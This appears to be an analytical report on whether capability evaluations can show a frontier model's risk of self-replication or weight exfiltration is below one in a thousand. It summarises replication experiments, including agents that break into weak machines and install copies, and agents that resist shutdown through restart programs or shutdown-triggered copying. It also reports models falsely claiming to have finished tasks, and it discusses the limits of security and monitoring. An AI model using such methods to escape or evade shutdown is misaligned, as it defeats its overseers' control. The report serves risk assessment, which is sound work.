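# Can capability evaluations show that a frontier model's risk of self-replication or weight exfiltration is below one in a thousand?

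## What a risk below one in a thousand would mean

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when it tries, rather than what it tends to do in ordinary use. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model. Some test whether the model could copy itself onto computers without authorisation and keep running there, or send its own weights out of the company. If the model fails, the developer has some reason to think the danger is small, but it is harder to say how small. The question is whether such failures can support a claim that the chance is below 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

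Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" in roughly this sense, for particularly capable systems that can do many kinds of task. Training such a model produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with that file and the necessary hardware can run the model. On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when someone wraps it in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, a memory and repeated steps, so that it can run a command, read the result and choose the next command. The same weights may fail at a task in a poor scaffold and succeed in a better one, so a test result applies to the model and the scaffold together.

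Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of the weights from the developer's systems, here by the model itself. Theft by people is a separate problem with different evidence. Self-replication means that a model sets up a working copy of itself, or of another model, on further computers without human help. Persistence means staying in operation on such computers for long periods, despite costs, faults and attempts at shutdown. Exfiltration and self-replication can each happen without the other. A model could send its weights to an outside server where nobody ever runs them, or it could install a freely downloadable model on a rented machine without taking anything secret. Saying that a model "tries" to do any of this means only that it takes steps towards the outcome, because a user told it to or because training left it with a tendency to, and implies nothing about inner experience.

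### Where the figure comes from

The 0.1% comes from the literature on safety cases. In a safety case, the developer of a system argues step by step that using it for a particular purpose is acceptably safe, and gives evidence for each step. The British nuclear industry began using the method formally in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and engineers in aerospace, carmaking and healthcare later took it up. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. Unlike a checklist, a safety case requires the developer to argue for an outcome, not just show that staff followed good procedure. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

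In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues applied the idea to catastrophic AI risk in *Safety Cases*. They define a safety case as a rationale that the probability of a catastrophe during a deployment is "estimated below an acceptable threshold (for example, 0.1%)". The number has no source beyond that example, and they don't derive it, so it is an illustration rather than an agreed standard. Elsewhere they advise regulators to set lower thresholds for worse outcomes, with a far stricter limit for the total disempowerment of humanity than for an accident that kills between 10 and 100 people.

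Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative objective of a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. For a one-year deployment, that is 10,000 times stricter than 0.1%. The events are comparable, since Clymer and colleagues have in mind catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI describes the goal in words rather than numbers. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". In November, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that at each stage it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

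An escape isn't yet a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues list "AI system weights won't leave the server" among the concrete claims into which a developer might break down the vaguer claim that no catastrophe will occur, but their 0.1% applies to the catastrophe. Applying it to escapes is an extra step, and whether the resulting limit is strict or lax depends on what escapes lead to. A developer that had shown that the yearly chance of an escape is at most 0.1% would, to meet the one-in-ten-million objective as well, have to show that at most one escape in 10,000 ends in an event with 1,000 deaths (0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001). Nobody has a record of past escapes from which to estimate that fraction.

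Older industries state their risk limits per unit of operation. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Because these limits have units, anyone can calculate the total risk they allow. For example, a fleet that flies ten million hours at the aviation limit has about a 1% chance of one such failure.

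AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which a developer promises to add safeguards. The alternative is a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that companies did not then seem to use risk thresholds, and two years later Ziosi and colleagues found that capability thresholds were still the usual criterion. Whether developers should commit to numbers at all is a separate dispute, but anyone who wants to say "below 0.1%" has to give a unit, as the aviation figure does.

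### One number, four claims

Suppose the 0.1% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A model in use gets more than one attempt. If each of n attempts has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance is about 1% for ten attempts and 9.5% for a hundred. To keep the total risk across 1,000 attempts to 0.1%, a developer would need to keep the chance of success on each attempt to about one in a million.

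Clymer and colleagues write down the same formula, for many AI systems at work side by side, and call it naive. Developers may notice failed attempts and react to them. Nor are attempts independent, because a model that fails without getting caught may have learned something about the defences. (These two corrections pull in opposite directions.) They then work through a simple policy in which the developer withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one clear attempt. What matters under that policy is whether an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one, and if attempts are otherwise independent the chance of that is

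P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. If the developer catches half of all attempts, the total risk is about 0.2%, however long the model would have kept trying. If it catches one in twenty, the total is about 2%. Detection therefore reduces the risk greatly, but even a developer that catches every failure still faces the 0.1% risk from the first attempt. The reduction also depends on monitoring, and a capability evaluation provides no evidence about how well that works.

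The 0.1% could also apply to a period of time instead of a single attempt. The deployment window is the period of use for which a safety claim is meant to hold, and Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators reassess the system before anyone extends it. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case might hold for two years, or that it might include a buffer for one year of expected improvement in scaffolds and prompts, after which the developer has to write a new one. The 0.1% figure means little without the length of the window, because a risk of 0.1% per month, at a steady rate, is about 1.2% per year.

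Feakins and colleagues object to the window for a different reason. They argue that safety engineers establish a system's safety through decisions made over its whole life, from design to decommissioning, and that the AI literature has reduced this to a check at release. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of how engineers designed them, not because test flights didn't end in crashes. This is a good objection to a developer whose only evidence is a round of tests before launch, but a weaker objection to the window itself. A probability has to cover some period, and evidence from design and training can bear on what will happen in that period, just as test results can.

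Besides a time period, the 0.1% figure must specify how many copies of the model it covers. A popular model runs as many copies at once, for users who bring their own instructions, tools and scaffolds. If each copy had a 0.1% risk of escaping, independent of the others, then at least one of 10,000 copies would almost certainly escape (over 99.9%). But copies of one model are far from independent, because they have the same weights, so in the same scaffold what one can do the others can do too. In the extreme case, either every copy is able to escape or none is, and the total risk for 10,000 copies is still 0.1%. If a developer knows only the risk for a single copy, the total could be anywhere between 0.1% and near certainty. Copies can also interact. Clymer and colleagues describe a scenario in which many copies attack at once, before the developer can tighten its controls in response to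 the first attack, and they say the developer should estimate that risk separately.

In the extreme case, all or none, the number has a quite different meaning. The 0.1% is the probability someone assigns to the model having the ability at all (odds of 999 to 1 against), rather than the rate at which something happens. The table compares this with the per-attempt meaning, assuming for simplicity that a model with the ability succeeds every time.

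| Number of attempts | Each attempt has its own independent 0.1% chance | 0.1% chance that the model has the ability at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |

The two columns agree for a single attempt, so people switch between the two meanings without noticing. But the meanings require different evidence. A tester who sees no success in 1,000 independent attempts has learned something about the success rate. She has learned only as much about the model's ability as the tests could show, and if they would have missed that ability the first time, they may well have missed it all 1,000 times.

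Real uncertainty usually combines the two. Say a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model has the ability, and that a model with the ability would succeed in 5% of its attempts. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is then 0.1% (2% × 5%). Over a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to almost 2%. It can't go above 2% however many attempts there are, because there is a 98% chance that the model lacks the ability. With enough attempts, the risk therefore depends almost entirely on how likely the model is to have the ability.

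In this report, "below 0.1%" means a justified degree of belief about one model over its deployment window. One model means one set of weights, with the safeguards and access that the developer has stated. An escape by any copy counts, whichever permitted user is using it. This is close to what Clymer and colleagues meant, since they refer to an estimate. They also allow developers to assign a probability to each claim in the argument and combine these into one figure, as engineers have done for some NASA spacecraft.

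The word "justified" is needed because anyone can claim to be 99.9% sure. The developer has to give reasons that a sceptical reviewer can check, and they have to be good enough that, if reviewers accepted a thousand claims of this strength, about one would turn out false. No such track record exists, nor will one soon, so the estimate would have to rest on an argument rather than on records of a great many flights, as a small risk estimate in aviation does. Ziosi and colleagues note that estimates for loss of control, the family of risks that includes escape, lack relevant historical data. They also warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Both points seem right, and they apply especially to a figure of 0.1%.

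### What has to happen for a model to get away

Several things have to go wrong in sequence, and the estimate is easier to inspect in pieces. Clymer and colleagues split the risk into the probability of at least one competent attempt during the window and the probability that an attempt then succeeds before the developer catches one. For a model that gets away and stays away, it helps to add persistence:

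P(lasting escape) = P(tries) × P(gets out, given that it tries) × P(persists, given that it is out).

Each term covers the whole window and all the copies. A developer might think there is a 1% chance that the model makes a serious attempt at some point in the window, a 50% chance that it gets out if it tries, and a 20% chance that it then keeps running for long. The product is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is exactly the threshold. These numbers are invented, but none of them looks extreme. A developer could reach one in a thousand while believing that its security would fail half the time, provided it had good grounds for the 1%.

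The terms to multiply depend on what the developer is claiming. If it is concerned about losing the weights themselves, persistence is left out of the product, because whoever receives the file can run the model and the harm is complete once the weights are out. The same invented numbers then give 1% × 50% = 0.5%, five times the limit. A developer with the same beliefs could therefore truthfully give 0.1% as the probability of a lasting escape but not of weight exfiltration. If a claim covers both harms, the probability that at least one occurs has to be under the limit. If each had a 0.1% chance and the two never occurred together, the chance of either would be 0.2%.

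Capability evaluations can't supply the 1%, because it concerns propensity, which is how likely a model is to attempt something it is able to do. A test in which the testers instruct the model to escape doesn't show how often it would try unprompted. The figure also depends on users, any one of whom may give the instruction. Developers who rest their case on capability therefore assume that the model will try, which sets P(tries) to 1 in the formula. They make what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Buhl and colleagues describe this as safety even if the system attempts to cause serious harm.

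That is cautious, but it makes the threshold much harder to meet. If the other two numbers stay the same, the product rises from 0.1% to 10%. To bring it back below 0.1%, the chance of getting out multiplied by the chance of persisting must fall by a factor of 100. If the two chances are equal, each must fall to about 3%. If the claim covers only exfiltration, the chance of getting out must itself be below 0.1%.

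Whether a model escapes also depends on the safeguards around it. Clymer and colleagues distinguish inability arguments from control arguments with the example of a robber who won't steal a diamond, either because he is an infant who can't walk yet or because he is in jail. Inability arguments correspond to the infant, while control arguments correspond to the jail and need evidence about the monitoring, isolation and network restrictions that contain the model. After a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A developer whose case rests purely on capability can't count any safeguards, so it has to show that a model that tried to escape without them would still fail.

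The risk that a model gets out and persists is the chance that it gets out multiplied by the chance that it persists once it is out. Suppose a developer's tests leave it 90% confident that the model could not get out and 99% confident that it could not persist. The developer should not simply multiply 10% by 1% to get 0.1%, because an escape would mean that the model is more capable than the tests suggested or that the tests were worse than the developer thought. Either should lower the 99%. If it falls to 70%, the risk is 10% × 30%, or 3%, which is thirty times the limit of one in a thousand.

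## Self-replication: what it takes and what has been measured

A model has replicated itself once a second copy is running on another computer and no longer needs the first. If a user tells a model to copy its own weights to another disk and it does, it hasn't yet replicated itself, because something still has to install the software that runs the weights, start it on a machine with suitable chips and connect it to a scaffold. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai put these requirements into a working definition in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The system has to act without human help, and the copy has to run, do whatever the original can do, and keep running if the original stops.

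Ordinary malware has copied itself from machine to machine for decades. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, outside expert O'Reilly compared self-replicating language models to such malware, but said that as far as he knew, nobody had yet made models replicate in the wild while running on the infected machines. A conventional worm is a small program that can run almost anywhere and spreads in ways its author chose in advance. Language models are much larger, and one used in recent experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two data-centre GPUs, the specialised chips that run models. Most computers therefore can't run it, and its size makes the transfer easier to notice. But the model can inspect an unfamiliar machine and work out what to do there.

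Persistence starts where replication ends. A copy that its unwilling host switches off after ten minutes has replicated but hasn't persisted.

### The steps to a surviving copy

The usual list of steps goes back to *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a 2023 report by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues. Their team later became METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. They describe an agent capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" as one that can make money, spend it on computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and notice when a plan is failing and try another. They deliberately left out weight exfiltration because they wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk if somebody else had already leaked or stolen the weights.

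The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, restored that step in *RepliBench*, its April 2025 set of replication tests. *RepliBench* uses a version of fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work backwards to everything that has to happen first. It identifies four abilities a model needs to replicate: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computers, installing a working copy, and persisting.

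How hard each step is depends on the model and on the route. If a model's developer publishes the weights, the model can download them. A closed model, which customers can use only through its developer's servers, would have to get its weights past the company's security. The model can then rent a computer from a cloud provider, which requires payment and often an identity check, or find and break into a machine that has both a security weakness and the right chips. After that, the copy has to keep running. A single suitable GPU rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so someone would have to pay roughly $700 to $1,400 a month to run a small model around the clock. Running on a hacked machine avoids that bill, but the owner may notice the lost computing power.

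*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat. In a passage quoted by Pan and colleagues, METR argues that the risk from misaligned AI is limited while people can easily catch harmful agents and shut them down. Replication gives agents ways to avoid shutdown, which raises that limit. Kinniment and colleagues had earlier argued that once copies can spread beyond human control, testers have to ask what a model could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which might use their resources to improve their own scaffolds or fine-tune themselves. An afternoon-long test does not put a useful upper limit on what a model could do under those conditions.

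Developers have nonetheless given replication less weight in deciding when to act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company adds safeguards, at first listed replication as a reason to move to a higher level of protection. Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and provides the most striking evidence that the ability has been growing in the meantime.

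### Tests of the separate steps

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and tested each on 12 tasks. The easier tasks included finding a password in a file system. The harder ones included downloading a language model and retraining it to handle longer texts, and obtaining a consenting student's login by deception. Humans overrode refusals because the aim was to learn what the agents could do rather than what they were inclined to do.

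The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the deception task, one agent researched the wrong person with the same name as its target, built an unconvincing web page, and got stuck signing up for web hosting. Another agent, which had to make sure its own program would restart after a fault, issued a command that would have killed the real program if it had been running on that machine. The researchers thought these tasks were considerably easier than replication in the wild, so they concluded that the agents were far from capable of it.

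That conclusion was sound for those four agents, but *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* also warns that the tests could not give good assurance about the next generation of models, or even about the same models after more fine-tuning. The team had seen a small example of this. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be more helpful and less harmful, not to replicate.

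*RepliBench* is broader, with 86 tasks in 20 families that span all four of AISI's abilities. The researchers tested five frontier models in sandboxed environments, simulating outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors where possible. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants in 9 families.

The score is "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. On a single task, a pass@10 of 50% corresponds to a success rate of about 7% per attempt, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). Pass@10 is more relevant than the per-attempt rate to a safety claim about a model that will get many attempts.

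The models did well at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as renting machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency transactions, and they could get weights out of simple security setups. They had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at faking an identity for the "know your customer" checks that financial services run, and they struggled to get weights past more realistic defences or to set up an agent that would keep running reliably. Models sometimes claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, or noticed that the environment was a simulation and refused to continue, so some of the failures may not reflect a lack of ability.

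AISI offers these results as evidence for inability arguments, reasoning that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate. It does not claim that a model that passes every component could put them together. The inference from failure is only as good as the list of components, though, and an agent needs a given component only if it has no way around it. The identity check is the clearest example, since it blocks an agent that wants a bank account but not one that gets its computers by breaking into them or has a human accomplice with a real passport.

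The scores have risen quickly. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 *RepliBench* evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models still did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computers, and worst at installing copies and keeping access.

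AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, because they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. For example, a model with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. But 13% is still 130 times the one-in-a-thousand limit, so the need to complete several steps doesn't by itself show that the risk is below that limit.

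The same report found no evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously. However, Air and colleagues describe a study by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and a job that was going badly. An inability argument does not need to settle whether models try to replicate, because it assumes that they do.

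### The Fudan experiments

Component tests don't show whether a model can carry out the whole sequence. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two models could. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, both freely downloadable, ten times each. Llama produced a live copy of itself in five trials and Qwen in nine. Both are weaker than OpenAI's and Google's flagship models, for which the companies had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk.

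In those trials, the agent was instructed to create a running instance "on the local device", so the copy ran on the same machine as the original. The group says it had earlier achieved replication between two computers on a local network and moved to an isolated machine for safety. In one failed trial, the agent killed a process it had identified as a possible obstacle, which turned out to be its own model.

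The 2025 paper used a more demanding setup and tested far more models. Of the 32 models, each given ten trials, 11 replicated at least once. The two best, from Mistral and Alibaba, succeeded in seven of ten trials, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Success rates rose with general ability, as measured by scores on a broad public benchmark (correlation of about 0.69).

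The agents' instructions included the address and login details of a service that provides machines. An agent that logged in got a new, unguarded container (an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer) with a GPU. The original container held a folder with the agent's weights, its scaffold code and a script for starting the model. The agent still had to copy the folder, install the software, run the start-up scripts and check that the copy answered. The researchers had deleted some items from the list of required software, so the agent had to notice what was missing. A trial succeeded if the copy responded to a tester's greeting.

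In the Fudan tests, the researchers supplied the weights and the computer, and the agents did the installing. Air and colleagues therefore class this as work in which the agent already has access to its target. But other groups' tests gave similar help. In the 2023 METR tasks, the testers gave the agent a cloud account, and it only had to install a small unrelated model, whereas the Fudan agents had to reproduce themselves.

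But help from the testers strengthens the case for inability when an agent still fails, and weakens the case for ability when it succeeds. The same shortcuts therefore make the failures METR reported earlier more persuasive and the Fudan group's later successes less so. The Fudan experiments do support the claim that by 2024 mid-sized models could install a working copy of themselves on an open machine, which is much narrower than the "red line" in the paper's title suggests.

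The results of the follow-up scenarios should be discounted in the same way. In one, Pan and colleagues report that an agent copied itself "without explicit instructions". But they had shown it a notice that the old system was about to be shut down permanently and asked it to keep the system operating through the upgrade, which comes close to an instruction. In another, which they ran once, they told an agent to prevent anyone from killing its process. It set up a background program that restarted the process after the researchers killed it. The 2024 paper describes another shutdown test, in which added code instructed the agent to copy itself when it received a signal to stop. The original shut down, but a copy kept running. The researchers did not go on to stop the background program or the copy, but a determined owner could have done so or unplugged the machine.

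### The Palisade experiment

Unlike the Fudan group, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research gave their agents no login for the target, so the agents had to break in before they could copy anything. Each run began with a single prompt that named a target machine. Without human help, the agent then had to find a weakness in a web application on that machine, obtain login details, take control, transfer a model and its scaffold, and get the copy to answer requests.

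Closed models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so these agents instead installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba. The results below leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Closed model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies of Qwen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
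| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

The samples are small, but the rise in the Claude models' success rates is much too large to be noise. The paper's error-bar method gives a 95% range of about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. Two consecutive GPT releases had no successes in 132 runs, but a model released four months after the second succeeded a third of the time.

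Nearly all of the rise from 6% to 81% came from better installation, not better hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs and Opus 4.5 in all 37, but both usually failed at later steps. Opus 4 transferred the weights in only 8 runs. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 and started the software in 26, but ended up with a model that answered in just 6. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs and had a working copy in 29. Installation was also the late step where AISI had found models weakest in 2025. A developer's inability argument that relied on that weakness would have stopped being valid within nine months.

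The comparison also suggests that the Fudan setup helped its agents considerably. Opus 4 is a far stronger model than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen that replicated in 70% of the Fudan trials, yet it nearly always failed at installation here. This is only a rough indication, because the two experiments used different scaffolds and copied models of different sizes.

The open models copied their own weights. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%) and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one GPU, in 16 of 48 (33%). Some open models could therefore replicate by 2026, which contradicts an assumption in the Fudan group's definition. Pan and colleagues had treated installing someone else's open model as the lesser danger because such a model could not replicate further. A closed model can therefore start a chain of copies without copying its own weights, although the later copies have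 only Qwen's level of ability.

The researchers tested whether copies could make further copies by launching Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it. In repeated laboratory runs with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third.

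The researchers built all the target machines to be broken into. Each had one planted weakness that was easy to exploit, no defensive software, and enough GPU memory for the model. Each also stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real web applications rarely do. The researchers say the main obstacle outside a test environment would probably be finding machines that are reachable, exploitable and equipped with suitable GPUs. They did not test whether the model could find such machines.

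In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried less about a model getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate known techniques. This seems right for the near future. But it does little to support a developer's claim that the risk is below 0.1%, because a claim that covers every permitted user also covers the criminals among them.

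Palisade also published a simulator, which The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes as an extrapolation of what would happen if agents could hack and spread as effectively in the real world. That "if" carries most of the weight. Suppose each copy keeps making attempts until somebody shuts it down. The number of copies grows only if the average copy succeeds more than once before then, that is, if

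attempts before shutdown × chance of success per attempt > 1.

At its 19% success rate, Qwen3.5-122B needs about six attempts to make a copy, and at the 6% measured on the third machine it needs about 17. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts would take 9 to 17 hours if failures take as long as successes. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate applies only to the first generation, because Opus installs a copy of Qwen, not of itself.

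Air and colleagues point out that organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, which would leave plenty of time for a model to replicate. But that figure describes intrusions in general, and one that moves 119 gigabytes and then occupies an organisation's most expensive chips may be detected sooner, although the researchers note that such traffic is routine at companies that work on AI. Nobody has measured either factor in the inequality outside a laboratory.

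### What nobody has measured

Together, the studies touch on every step, but no single study covers the whole route without help. The table shows which steps involved help.

| Study | Weights | Computers and money | Working copy | Survival and shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Left out on purpose | Separate tasks, some with accounts supplied | Separate task, small unrelated model | Separate task: restart after a fault |
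| *RepliBench* | Tested against simulated security | Tested on simulated services | Tested | Separate technical tasks |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Supplied | Login supplied | Tested | One run against one kill command |
| Air and colleagues | Supplied | Break-in to a named, deliberately weak machine | Tested | Not tested |

The last column has the least data, though a claim about lasting escape depends on it most. Fudan's trials ended after two hours at most, and Palisade's longest reported chain lasted less than three. Runs this short can't show whether a copy would last for months or only days. If defenders had a 50% chance per day of finding and removing a copy, it would have a 93% chance of surviving for 2 hours and 41 minutes. If they had a 1% chance per day, it would have a 99.9% chance, so a three-hour test would give almost the same result in both cases. Over six months, the first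 copy is virtually certain to be gone, while the second has about a 16% chance of surviving.

To survive for months, an agent would also have to evade people who learn from its behavior. The owners of the machines would look for whatever was using their chips, cloud providers would close accounts, and security companies would circulate descriptions of the intruder once one had caught it. The agent could respond by spreading out, lying low or changing its methods. None of these experiments included a defender. AISI listed end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as future work and said that these are hard to build because real systems are complex. Nobody can run the most informative experiment, which would be to release a self-replicating agent on the internet and see how long it takes to get rid of it.

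There is also no measurement of whether an agent can support itself. *RepliBench* tests whether a model can extract money from simulated people, and Palisade's agents took over computers without paying for them. Neither test required an agent to earn a thousand dollars every month while its income and accounts came under scrutiny. No frontier model has been shown to run a copy of itself rather than of Qwen. Doing so would require the model's own weights and, for the largest models, much more hardware than two GPUs.

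Each of these gaps is one more thing that a model would have to get right, and they may well be large obstacles. But to argue that a model is unable to overcome them, a developer needs tests that the model took and failed, and there are hardly any for long-term survival. The failures on record are those of early-2025 models that couldn't set up a reliable agent. A developer with a model at the level of Opus 4.6 can no longer argue that it would fail at installation, at least on an undefended machine. The developer has to argue instead that the model would fail to get the weights out, or to keep a copy running while people try to shut it down.

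## Weight exfiltration: what it takes and what has been measured

To exfiltrate its weights, a model has to get past its developer's security. An agent trying to replicate can look for the weakest suitable machine on the internet, but a closed model's weights sit on machines that the developer chooses, configures and monitors. The difficulty of exfiltration therefore depends as much on the developer's security as on the model's capabilities.

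Exfiltration is complete once a usable copy of the weights is on storage the developer doesn't control. The model has to reach a machine that holds the weights in readable form, copy them, and move the copy out of the developer's network before anyone stops the transfer.

### What counts as exfiltration

Most news about models "escaping" isn't about weight exfiltration, because an agent's weights and its actions are usually on different computers. The weights are on the servers that compute the model's output, while the agent's commands run in a sandbox. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox can act in places where it shouldn't, but it still depends on its developer's servers. The developer can switch those off, but can't switch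 off a copy of the weights on somebody else's machine.

A model could also start an unauthorised run of itself on the developer's own chips. The weights would never leave the developer's network, so limits on outgoing traffic wouldn't prevent this. The developer would still own the hardware, though, and could stop the run once it found out.

Theft of model weights by people has a longer record than exfiltration by models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, identifies at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It also lists 38 ways to attack weights. A model can't carry out some of these attacks, such as an armed break-in, by itself, but it may be as good as a human thief at exploiting software flaws or persuading an employee to reveal a password. If an authorised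 user tells a model to take its weights and it does, that still counts as exfiltration by the model.

RAND includes attacks in which someone trains an imitation of a model on its outputs. This isn't exfiltration, because no copy of the weights leaves, though the imitation may be nearly as useful. Losing a company's research know-how isn't exfiltration either. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can pass on some of that knowledge, whereas the weights are a single digital object, which makes them easier to guard.

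### An ability relative to a defence

Whether a model can exfiltrate its weights depends partly on how the network it runs on is secured. If the weights are in an ordinary folder on a machine with an open internet connection, exfiltration takes little more than a copy command. In AISI's *RepliBench* tests, models from early 2025 could already get weights out of simple setups. A model that succeeds in such a setup might fail every time if the weights are encrypted and the only way out is a narrow channel for text.

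A pure inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues define it, requires that the model could not cause the harm even on unmonitored servers. That requirement is sensible for many dangers, such as designing a weapon, but it is too strict for exfiltration, because without defences there is almost nothing for the model to fail at. The developer has to claim instead that the model can't get past a named set of defences, which requires evidence about the defences as well as the model. Part of its case is then a control argument.

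### What "basic security measures" could mean

A developer might say that its model can't get past "basic security measures". That phrase needs a definition, which RAND's five security levels can provide. For each level, RAND names the attackers a system should be able to stop and lists the minimum measures it would need.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures | Independent layers of security |
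|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login | No number given |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive interactions, tracking of copies, outside reviews | No number given |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder | Two |
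| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network | Eight |

From here on, "basic security measures" means SL2, which is the most natural reading. RAND describes SL2 as mainly the fundamentals and the latest industry best practices, applied everywhere without blind spots. SL1 is too low, since RAND considers it sufficient only against the most trivial attackers.

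But RAND's measures against insiders start at SL3, although it calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A model that works as an agent inside the company is in much the same position as an insider, with an account, tools and often a legitimate reason to read internal files. A company can therefore meet SL2 in full without any measure aimed at an attacker in the model's position.

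The levels also don't translate into probabilities. RAND writes that a system at a given level can "likely" thwart the corresponding attackers, which is a much weaker claim than 99.9%. It based the levels on interviews with more than 30 experts, not on trials, and the experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND also scored the feasibility of each attack for a single operation, not for repeated attempts.

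Adding security layers reduces the risk this quickly only if the layers fail independently. Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of failing against a particular model. Two independent layers would both fail 1% of the time, three 0.1% of the time and four 0.01%, which would put SL4 below the one-in-a-thousand limit. (The 10% is invented, and RAND gives no such figures.) But if the model is good at finding unknown flaws in software, and every layer is software, the layers are likely to fail together. RAND seems to have had a similar concern about SL4, where it no longer trusts software for critical security and wants the protection in hardware.

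RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. Others have since begun to turn it into requirements for data centres, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version, but somebody would still have to build what it describes.

### Why the size of the file matters

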